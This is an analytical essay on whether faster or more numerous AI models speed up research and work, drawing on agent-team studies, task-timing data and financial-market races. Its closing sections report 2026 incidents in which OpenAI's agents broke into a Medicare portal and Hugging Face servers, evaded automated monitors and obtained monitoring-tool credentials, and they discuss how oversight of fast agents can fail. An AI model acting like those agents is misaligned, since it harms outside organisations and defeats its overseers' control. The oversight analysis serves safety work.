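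Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's labs happen to be at the point where more thinking stops helping. The computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and neither computing nor labour has become useless in that time. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) replied that the real limit may be the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, a number that did not grow in the same way. The commenter suggested that extra computing might well have stopped helping if researchers had never been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet.

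The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The fast lab can run many of them, and it can make good use of its extra years of thought if results from small models predict what happens in large ones. Otherwise, it has to wait for the next large run.

### Teams of agents

Copies that share a job also have to coordinate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined up their results. In the other three, they discussed the task with one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

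The results depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63% and a single agent scored 35%, a relative gain of 81% for the team. One agent could study regulatory filings while another looked at the news, and neither needed the other's results. In PlanCraft, which involves making objects in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 57% and every kind of team scored between 17% and 35%, a relative drop of 39% to 70%.

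One PlanCraft task shows why. A single agent makes a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into position and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

The effects on other tasks were smaller. In web research, agents that discussed their findings did 9% better than a single agent, but agents that never communicated did 35% worse. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent, though Kim and colleagues used only 20 of its problems. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, better models will gain less from working with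 copies of themselves. But the pattern is only a rough guide, because the statistical model it comes from explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total number of turns as a single agent, so each member had fewer. The study therefore shows the effect of dividing a fixed budget, not of adding copies that each have a full budget. Extra copies might still have helped with the financial work and might have hurt performance less in PlanCraft, but they could not have shortened the three steps needed to make a wall.

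Adding agents also adds communication. Ten agents that all talk to one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each agent reports only to a coordinator, a hundred agents need just 100 links, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency did not rise steadily with the number of agents, and that a fixed coordination structure reduced the overhead. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

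### Whether copies work together better than people

People who expect more from adding copies reply that copies of a model should coordinate far better than human colleagues. They have the same knowledge and habits, so they don't have to learn how to work together. An owner can let one agent study a project for a week, then copy it and its notes a hundred times, so that every copy already understands the work. The copies don't compete for promotion or leave for another company, and they can read one another's reports in seconds. If they are right, λ could be closer to 1 for machines than for people.

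The first advantage is real, because a new employee may need months to reach the point where a copied agent starts. But the copies begin to differ as soon as they work on different things, and they can share what they learn afterwards only through messages. Kim and colleagues argue that these messages leave out much of what a single agent keeps in its record. Longer contexts and faster reading should reduce this loss, and most of the teams in their study used models that are now at least a year old.

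Identical copies also duplicate more work than human researchers do, partly because the humans have different training and hunches. A hundred copies of one model, given the same problem, are likely to try similar ideas first and make the same mistakes, which could lower λ rather than raise it. An owner can tell each copy to take a different approach, or use models from several companies, but then loses some of the shared habits that made coordination easy.

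### An experiment that needs no fast chips

Researchers could fairly easily compare extra speed with extra copies directly, even without a fast model. On a task with no outside delays, a model that runs ten times as fast for a day writes the same text as an ordinary model that runs for ten days. So researchers could give one agent ten days on a problem, give ten copies with shared notes one day each, and compare the results. Repeating this with 1, 10 and 100 copies would give an estimate of λ for machines, which is more useful here than any estimate from human laboratories.

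The tasks would need a reliable check and enough depth for one discovery to lead to another. Unsolved problems in Lean have both. Epoch AI has suggested measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and the number of attempts. A fair test would keep the model, the software and the total cost fixed, and report every failure. It should also include some research engineering tasks like those in RE-Bench, since results from pure mathematics may not carry over to work with messier evidence.

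The same problems could test Vinge's question of whether extra speed can make up for a less capable mind. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for at most $271 each, while the older GPT-5.5 failed with $300. Researchers could give GPT-5.5 a hundred times that budget, first as one long attempt and then as a hundred separate ones. If it finds a solution, extra speed could make up for the difference between the two models on that problem. If it still fails, extra speed probably isn't enough.

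## How much faster whole tasks get

A model that writes 14 times as fast rarely finishes a job 14 times as fast, because an agent also waits for programs, websites and people. How much faster the job gets depends on the work. In the best direct comparison so far, a speedup of up to 14 times per token made office tasks 5.6 times faster. For a group of programmers using ordinary coding agents, the same speedup would have cut the agents' response time by a little over a third.

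### One model at two speeds

The simplest test is to run the same model on the same tasks at two speeds. Cerebras did this on 31 July with GPT-5.6 Sol, using GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable knowledge work. Both the slower version and the faster one, called Ultrafast, ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with medium reasoning. Er reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster, with no loss of quality.

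If Ultrafast reached its advertised maximum of 14 times the Standard speed, Amdahl's law gives the share of time, *p*, that the standard version spent generating text:

5.6 = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/14), so p = 0.88

Generation would then have taken 88% of the time, and even a model that wrote instantly would have finished only 8.7 times sooner.

This limit is uncertain because Er gives no token speeds for the test. If Ultrafast generated tokens only 8 times as fast as the standard version, generation took 94% of the time and the limit rises to 16 times. Er also doesn't say which slower tier Ultrafast was compared with. OpenAI's fast mode runs Sol at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed, and 14 divided by 2.5 is exactly 5.6. If Cerebras compared Ultrafast with fast mode, the whole task may have sped up as much as token generation did, which would be surprising for an agent that also runs programs.

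Cerebras also timed Ultrafast against Claude Fable 5 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. Ultrafast was 11 times as fast per token, but the two models ran in different agents and probably wrote different numbers of tokens, so the difference between 11 and 7 does not measure time lost to waiting.

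### Delays between calls

An agent calls its model again after every tool result, and each call adds a fixed delay while the provider's servers check the request, turn the text into tokens and run safety filters. According to *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026), this delay hardly mattered when OpenAI's main models wrote about 65 tokens a second. With GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI was preparing to launch at over 1,000 tokens a second, users would have spent much of their time waiting for the ordinary processors that handle requests.

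Agents are especially sensitive to these delays because they write so little in each call. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions and found that the median call produced 214 tokens. That takes 3.3 seconds at 65 tokens a second and 0.2 seconds at 1,000. If each call also has half a second of overhead, the total falls from 3.8 seconds to 0.7, so a model that writes 15 times as fast completes the call only about five times as fast.

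OpenAI's engineers first stored more data in memory and removed some network trips, which improved the time to first token by close to 45%. But the servers still reprocessed the whole conversation at every call, so the engineers built a connection that stays open for the whole job and lets the servers process mostly what is new. Yu and Nathan say this work made agent loops 40% faster end to end, though early customers reported gains of "up to 40%".

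Other services may have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex users waited about 3.1 seconds per call for the first token. The median call then wrote 184 tokens at around 61 a second, which took another 3 seconds. Making only the writing 14 times as fast would cut such a call from 6.1 seconds to 3.3. The 5.6-fold gain on GDPval therefore suggests that OpenAI and Cerebras had shortened the other delays too.

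### How agents divide their time

In everyday programming, agents spend more time running tools than generating text. In Zhu and colleagues' records, which cover 43 developers up to June 2026, tools took 59.8% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer. Generation took 41.0%, and the total exceeds 100% because the two sometimes overlapped. With a model 14 times as fast, the same work would have gone about 1.6 times as fast, and with an instant model, only 1.7 times as fast.

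These totals don't show the large difference between short and long requests. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median time spent on tools was only 0.3 seconds, so faster writing would shorten most requests a great deal. But tool calls of over a minute, such as long test runs, made up 85% of tool time, though they were only 4% of all tool calls. A programmer with a faster model would notice the improvement many times a day but still wait nearly as long for the biggest jobs.

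The 59.8% probably overstates the share of time that a faster model could not reduce. It includes calls that hand work to a second agent, which also spends much of its time generating text, as well as questions to the user and some of the time spent waiting for permission to run a command. The developers were mostly computing researchers recording their own work, and they may run more long experiments than a typical programmer.

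Measurements of other agents range from almost all generation to almost none:

- *Coding benchmarks.* *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that models took 40% to 45% of the time on coding tasks. Starting the agent and its isolated workspace took another 31% to 48%, more than running the tools did. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) put local tools at 39% of the time in coding and 62% in answering questions from stored documents.
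- *Web research.* In *SPORK* (2026), tools took 37% of the time on BrowseComp, which involves searching and reading web pages. Half the tool calls there took 1.2 seconds or less, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.
- *General assistance.* Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open models on two H100 chips. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, tools took up to 28.7% of the time.
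- *Operating a desktop.* *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed agents that use a computer through its screen. Model calls for planning and for reviewing progress took 76% to 96% of the time.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering ten kinds of agent. In five of them, tools and their surroundings took at least as much time as the model. The table's last column shows how much sooner each kind of work would finish if the model generated text instantly and nothing else changed.

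| Work | Share of time spent generating | Gain from instant generation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a desktop, 2025 | 76–96% | 4 to 25 times | *OSWorld-Human* |
| General assistance | At least 71% | At least 3.5 times | Yuan and colleagues |
| Web research | At most 63% | Up to 2.7 times | *SPORK* |
| Coding benchmarks, without start-up | At most 61% | Up to 2.6 times | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
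| Coding benchmarks, with start-up | 40–45% | 1.7 to 1.8 times | *AgentCgroup* |
| Everyday programming | 41% | 1.7 times | Zhu and colleagues |
| Operating a desktop, 2026 | Under 30% | Up to 1.4 times | Chang and colleagues |
| Automated machine learning research | At most 10% | Up to 1.1 times | Chang and colleagues |

The two rows on operating a desktop nearly contradict each other, although both studies used tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. In the 2025 study, the agents stopped to plan and review with long prompts, and model calls took most of the time. In the 2026 study, which used a different agent and model, the simulated desktop took over 70% of the time. The share of time spent on generation therefore depends on the setup as well as the task. Chang and colleagues also say of their own results that whether generation or the tools look like the bottleneck depends on how slow the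 model and the workspace are.

Engineers can speed up the tools too. In a real search service that Chang and colleagues studied, 27% of the distinct queries were repeated, and these accounted for 67% of all searches. Storing the results saved 19% of the total search time. Engineers could probably also reduce the long start-up times reported in *AgentCgroup*, for example by keeping workspaces ready.

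An agent can also save time by taking fewer steps. Yuan and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 4 on data analysis tasks with its reasoning switched on and off. It averaged 18 rounds of tool use with reasoning and 109 without, including one task that took 786. Much of the difference came from failed file edits. Without reasoning, the model tried 2,757 edits across the tasks, and 95% failed. A faster model that used some of its speed to reason before acting might also spend less time on tools. The effect depends on the model, since Alibaba's Qwen gained much less from reasoning in the same tests.

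### Waiting for people

In Zhu and colleagues' records, the agent spent 92.3% of the time from the start of a session to its end waiting for the user's next message. Much of this was idle time, because people left sessions open overnight or for days. If we cap each wait at an hour, waiting for the user still takes up 64.3% of the time, tools 21.2% and generation 14.5%. A model that generated text instantly would then make a session only 1.17 times as fast.

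A gap in one session doesn't necessarily mean the user is idle, because some people run several agents at once and may be working in another session.

A faster agent might also shorten the gaps. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher whom Er quotes, used to wait a couple of minutes for a task. Ultrafast now finishes it "before I even have the opportunity to context-switch". Suppose a programmer who has to wait two minutes starts something else and comes back after twelve. If the agent answers in ten seconds, the programmer stays, and the faster answer saves nearly twelve minutes instead of the roughly two that Amdahl's law would predict.

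Wang works for the company that sells the service, and people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, because the trial used models from early 2025. But measuring how much time Ultrafast saves still requires timing users' work rather than relying on their impressions.

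### From code to finished software

Larger studies of programmers have followed the work past writing code, through review and release. They compare work with and without AI, not fast models with slow ones, and standard token speeds changed little during the studies. They are still useful here because AI made one stage much faster while people remained responsible for most of the others.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied data on 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the main code. Conditions were good for meeting the goal, because the company paid for AI tools and didn't limit how much each person used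 them.

It took ten months to reach the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after about nine months. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the new pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Most of the gain was in newer projects, with very little in old ones.

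By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, but the number per developer had only doubled. Its developers still had to decide what to build, explain it to the agent and check the result. These steps probably limited the gain more than the speed of writing code did.

Code review quickly came under strain. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. This suggests quality held up, although some software problems take years to appear.

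He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output, using coworkers whose AI use had not changed to account for general trends. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers see their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Much of the gain can also disappear after the code is merged. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and counted their commits, the individual changes that programmers save as they work. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

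Releases of finished software rose far less. MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a 30% increase, while LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports 20%. Either way, most of the extra activity did not lead to extra releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain this with an economic model in which AI and human effort can replace each other only to a limited extent. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, output would need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. If AI and human effort initially matter equally, and we set each to 1 at the start, then:

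output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even infinite AI effort would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the result is close to the reported rise in releases. In such a process, almost all the benefit of a faster model comes from the first threefold increase in AI effort, and larger gains require more human effort.

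The elasticity reflects how firms worked during the study, and it could rise if they let AI do more of the reviewing, testing and planning. The company that He and colleagues studied had already automated much of its code review. However, app use did not increase, which suggests a limit that faster development may not remove. People have only so much time for apps, so more apps may just compete for the same users.

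### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model might need 20 minutes or two days for such a task, so the horizon doesn't measure how fast or how long a model works.

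GPT-6 Astra spent 15 and 16 hours on its first two Erdős solutions, but those times don't show how long a mathematician would have taken.

Even a model that works very quickly at the edge of its horizon may save little time. Suppose it attempts a 12-hour task in half an hour, a person takes two hours to check the result, and the person does the whole task by hand if the model has failed. With a 50% success rate, the average time is:

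0.5 + 2 + (0.5 × 12) = 8.5 hours

That is 1.4 times as fast as working without the model. If the model were instant, the average would fall only to 8 hours. If it kept its original speed but succeeded 90% of the time, the average would fall to 3.7 hours, which is 3.2 times as fast. For work like this, developers would save customers more time by making models more reliable than by making them faster. Speed matters more if a computer can check the result, because the model can then try again with little time lost.

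A longer time horizon can speed up whole tasks even if the model writes no faster, because a person can hand over a longer piece of work at once and the agent stops less often to wait for instructions.

### Automated AI research

One of the ten agents that Chang and colleagues tested does small-scale AI research, writing and running machine learning experiments on its own. A single task can take several hours. Running the experiments took 90% of the time, so with a model that responded instantly, the agent would have done the same work only about 1.1 times as fast.

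OpenAI describes a much larger gain. Its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI says that with Ultrafast they can increasingly repeat this cycle several times during the working day, but it gives no measurements. For a 12-hour run to shrink to three hours when the model writes 14 times as fast, generation must have taken at least 81% of the original time. That is plausible if the experiments mainly test how a language model behaves, since such tests consist largely of generating text, but not if they mainly train new models, unless the researchers also change what they train.

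In Chang and colleagues' test, the workspace, which included graphics processors for the experiments, made up over 99% of the cost. So if the agent's model had a fast mode like Anthropic's, with 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, using it would add less than 5% to the cost of the task and save up to 6% of the time. A laboratory in a hurry might well pay for that, but it would not speed up research much.

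A model would save more time by using its extra speed to choose better experiments than by finishing its thinking sooner. Suppose a ten-hour project consists of one hour of thought and nine hours of experiments. A model that writes 14 times as fast could finish its thinking in about four minutes, and the project would take 9.1 hours. Or it could use the whole hour to do 14 times as much reasoning. If that allowed it to skip half of the experiments, the project would take 5.5 hours.

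This arithmetic does not show that more reasoning would make half of the experiments unnecessary. Some experiments are worth running because nobody can predict the result. The 90% figure also comes from one agent on one set of tasks. Training may take up a larger share of the time in larger projects, and a much smaller share in research on how to use existing models.

### A test in real work

OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 at both standard and Ultrafast speeds, so a company could run a much better trial than any of these. It could randomly assign each task to one speed, keeping the model, tools and reasoning setting the same. For each task, it would record the time spent on generation, tools, servers and waiting for people. It should also record when users received the finished work, because Demirer and colleagues' results show how misleading commit counts can be.

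Before the trial, the company could use Amdahl's law to predict the gain, based on how much of their time its agents spend generating. A smaller gain than predicted would mean some other step had become slower. For example, human review might slow down if more work arrived at once. A larger gain would mean people or agents had found better ways to organise the work. The trial should last most of a year, since the developers in He and colleagues' study took about nine months to double their output.

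A research laboratory could do the same with its projects, giving both groups the same computing power for experiments. It would need to judge the results by how much they improved a model, not by the number of experiments. If the fast group made the same discoveries only slightly sooner, experiments would be the main limit. If it made better discoveries, faster thinking would be making up for a shortage of experiments.

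## Contests and oversight when one side is much faster

Finishing 1% sooner saves only 1% of the time in ordinary work, but it can decide a contest, because whoever acts first may take the prize or stop the other side from acting. An agent that is only 1.7 times as fast on a whole task may still finish before every rival. Oversight is similar, because a person who wants to stop a machine has to act before it finishes.

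### Speed in place of strength or intelligence

Gwern borrows an idea from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. A controller can succeed by reacting quickly, by acting powerfully and accurately, or by choosing its actions intelligently, and more of one can make up for less of another. Even a crude robot arm can do surprising things if it corrects its movements every few milliseconds.

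Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest of Gwern's examples. Two people who choose at random each win a third of the rounds. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round, because it sees which shape the person's hand is forming and makes the shape that beats it. Its speed lets it choose second in a game where both players are supposed to choose at once, so it needs no insight into its opponent.

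But a robot hand ten times as fast would do no better, because the first one already wins every round. The result depends on whether one side can react before the other finishes its move, which we can't tell from a speed ratio such as 14 or 10,000.

Gwern also mentions AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for StarCraft, a game in which players command armies in real time. Such programs quickly become superhuman at moving individual units, and can win through this skill without much strategy. Researchers therefore limit the programs' speed, but nobody would enforce such a limit outside a game. Viruses are very simple, but they can also win through speed, by reproducing too fast for many of their opponents.

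The trade between intelligence and speed may become a bad one at the extremes. Gwern accepts that a somewhat smarter program could make up for a lot of lost speed in the robot hand example. The examples also come from contests where players don't have to wait for each other to move. In chess, a program that replies instantly gets no extra moves, so its speed helps only if it uses the saved time to think. Lawsuits and negotiations are more like chess, while a cyberattack is more like StarCraft, because an intruder may make hundreds of moves before the defender makes one.

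### Races in financial markets

Trading firms have paid for speed for years, so financial markets offer some of the best measurements of what a small lead is worth. When a share's price rises on one exchange, other exchanges can briefly still hold offers to sell it at the old price, and a fast trader can buy the shares before their owners cancel the offers. Everyone can see the new price, so the profit goes to whoever reacts first. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

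Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that competition had shortened the time in which a trader could take these trading opportunities but had not made them smaller or rarer. Firms therefore had to keep getting faster to earn the same profits. They consider this race wasteful because, under the exchanges' rules, somebody earns the profit however fast everyone becomes.

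When traders race for the same trade, ordinary market data leaves out the losers because their orders fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including those for failed orders. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in these shares.

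The winner of a race most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast takes about 1,300 millionths of a second to write one token, so it would lose these races to far simpler programs.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money, measured by the price one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races. Other firms supplied 58% of the offers that racers took but took only 20% themselves, so much of the profit came from slower traders. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. They cost investors roughly £5 for every £100,000 traded.

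Being faster therefore earned these firms a steady income but not control of the market. Their rivals could buy similar equipment, and each race had a small prize. Other contests may differ on both points. A single successful cyberattack, for example, can do far more damage than the £2 at stake in one of these races.

### The Flash Crash

Fast systems can also turn a bad instruction into a crisis before people understand what is happening. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were falling, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, the US stock market regulator, testified that the Dow Jones index was down about 1.5% by 2 p.m. Later that afternoon, the main indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC.

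A fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. When the same manager made a similar sale earlier, partly by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The pause probably worked by interrupting the automatic selling long enough for buy orders to collect, rather than by giving people time to think, since a person can read about 20 words in five seconds.

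The pause did not end the crisis everywhere. Many of the almost 8,000 individual shares and funds that traded that day suffered similar swings. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45, and that the selling program kept running until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini's trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the day's turmoil and traded much as they had on the three previous days. In a survey that June, however, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the turmoil mainly on overreliance on computers and on high-frequency trading. Much of the trouble came from a single program that followed a poor rule and that nobody stopped, though the same rule would have done less harm if the program had run over five hours.

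### Auctions on a timer

Budish and colleagues would replace continuous trading with auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in each interval and trade them at a single price. A trader with a lead of 10 millionths of a second would benefit only from news that arrives in the last 10 millionths before an auction:

share of news for which the lead matters = lead ÷ interval = 0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001

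That is one piece of news in 10,000, and for the rest, traders would have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut a standard measure of investors' trading costs by 17%. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argued in a letter to the CFTC that auctions should also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available to absorb a sudden sale.

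Auctions held at short intervals would not work as well against a large lead in speed. If a model needs ten seconds to respond to news and a person needs an hour, auctions would have to be many hours apart to make the difference unimportant. Contracts for public buildings often work somewhat like this, with sealed bids due on the same date. The fast bidder gains nothing by finishing early, but can still use the time to compare a thousand designs while a slower rival compares three.

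Trading halts are easier to adapt to language models, at least those that a company runs on its own machines, because the company can stop generating tokens at any moment, much as an exchange can stop trades. But the company has no warning sign as simple as a falling price. Nobody can stop every copy of an open model that thousands of people run themselves. A halt can also come too late, because it cannot recall a file that an agent has already copied.

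### Too much to read

A stream of 750 tokens a second produces 2.7 million tokens in an hour, or about 2 million words. A person reading 238 words a minute would need about 142 hours to read them, so keeping up would take about 142 people reading at once. If the stream never stopped and each person worked 40 hours a week, it would take almost 600 people. A stream of 54 tokens a second would need ten readers at a time.

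Fourteen ordinary streams produce about as much text to read as one fast stream, so a company that adds copies has the same reading problem as one that adds speed. But greater speed also leaves people less time to intervene. A job of 2.7 million tokens takes about 14 hours at 54 tokens a second and one hour at 750. A supervisor who looks in every two hours can check the slow agent six times before it finishes, but may not see the fast one until the job is over.

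People could read a random 1% of the passages, which would take about 85 minutes for each hour of the fast stream's output. They would have a 1% chance of catching a violation that shows up in only one passage, and a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching one that shows up in 100. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover repeated violations but a poor way to stop a single harmful act.

### Two breaches in 2026

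In June and July, agents OpenAI was running internally gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and test runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

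The July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was larger. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of this activity took place within 13 hours. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI discovered four days later that the agents were its own.

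| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Access began | 19 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI identified it | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Time until OpenAI knew | Up to 54 days | 9 days |
| OpenAI notified the owner | 10 September | About 20 July |
| Time until notification | 83 days | About 9 days |

Most of the evidence suggests the main problem was a lack of attention. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on the tests that led to the July breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with hindsight.

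An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view, as its title suggests. In September an independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

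Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, gives about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents over roughly four and a half days in July. That averages one every 22 seconds, a pace that a few people working in shifts could match. The agents were faster in bursts, and the records may be incomplete, but people could probably have followed much of the activity if they had known where to look.

The amount of data did make the search harder. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters report, cites four people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said its staff sometimes struggle to keep up with several fast tests at once. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. A person spending one minute on each run would need more than 8,000 years of full-time work to check a billion runs, so OpenAI's review must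 have relied heavily on software. That software could presumably have found the Medicare breach sooner if the company had used it sooner.

Speed could matter more in a future breach. Suppose an intrusion takes 13 hours and staff stop it after 30 minutes, when the agents are about 4% of the way through. If the agents worked 14 times as fast and had nothing to wait for, the intrusion would take 56 minutes, and staff would stop it more than halfway through. Real intruders also wait for networks and other computers, so the difference would be smaller. Still, a response quick enough to stop agents at standard speed could be too slow to stop them on a fast tier.

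### Ways to oversee a fast system

A second model can read what an agent writes and usually keep up, because language models read much faster than they write. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Eventually, the company wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

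Monitoring uses computing power, and false alarms take up staff time. Suppose ten runs in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts are real. Checking the false alarms at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, and staff who see a hundred of them for every real alert may stop taking alerts seriously. Shutting down flagged runs automatically would save those hours but interrupt about 1,000 harmless runs. In a market, a false alarm may pause trading for only five seconds, but stopping a large training run can be expensive.

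Automated monitors can also fail in ways that people do not. According to The Next Web, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that the agents in the July breach evaded automated checks but tried less hard to avoid humans. The agents also obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools. A company that relies entirely on software to watch its agents therefore needs to protect that software from them.

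Defenders can use fast models too. OpenAI uses Ultrafast in its incident response, and Hugging Face investigated the July attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But fast analysis depends on good records, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* suggests that companies still can't see enough of what agents do.

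Defenders also have to test a repair before they install it, so faster analysis shortens only part of their work. An attacker, meanwhile, can try something else. Disconnecting the affected system is quicker, but its users then lose the service. Both sides may pay for speed just to keep up with each other, as the trading firms did, and people may find it harder to follow what either side is doing.

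A company could instead require a person's approval before fast agents take certain actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions at four seconds each, just under seven minutes of work. If five of them need approval, and each approval takes five minutes, the job takes about 32 minutes. Making the agent 14 times as fast would then save only about six minutes. Customers who pay for speed will be tempted to remove the approvals, so it makes sense to keep them for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending money.

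Approval also does little good if reviewers stop reading, as some may have done at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Something outside the agent has to be able to enforce the rule, such as a bank that won't release a payment until a person confirms it. The agents in July had already gone beyond what OpenAI permitted, so an instruction to wait might not have stopped them.

### Separating speed from inattention

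A laboratory could test how much speed matters to oversight by running one model at standard and Ultrafast speed in a closed simulation with planted opportunities to break the rules. Some overseers would work unaided, some would receive alerts from a monitor, and in some runs software would pause the agent automatically. The researchers would count how many violations each arrangement stopped in time and how many harmless jobs it interrupted. If people with alerts did equally well at both speeds, better monitoring would be enough for agents of that speed. If they did much worse against the fast agent, that agent would need automatic pauses or mandatory delays.

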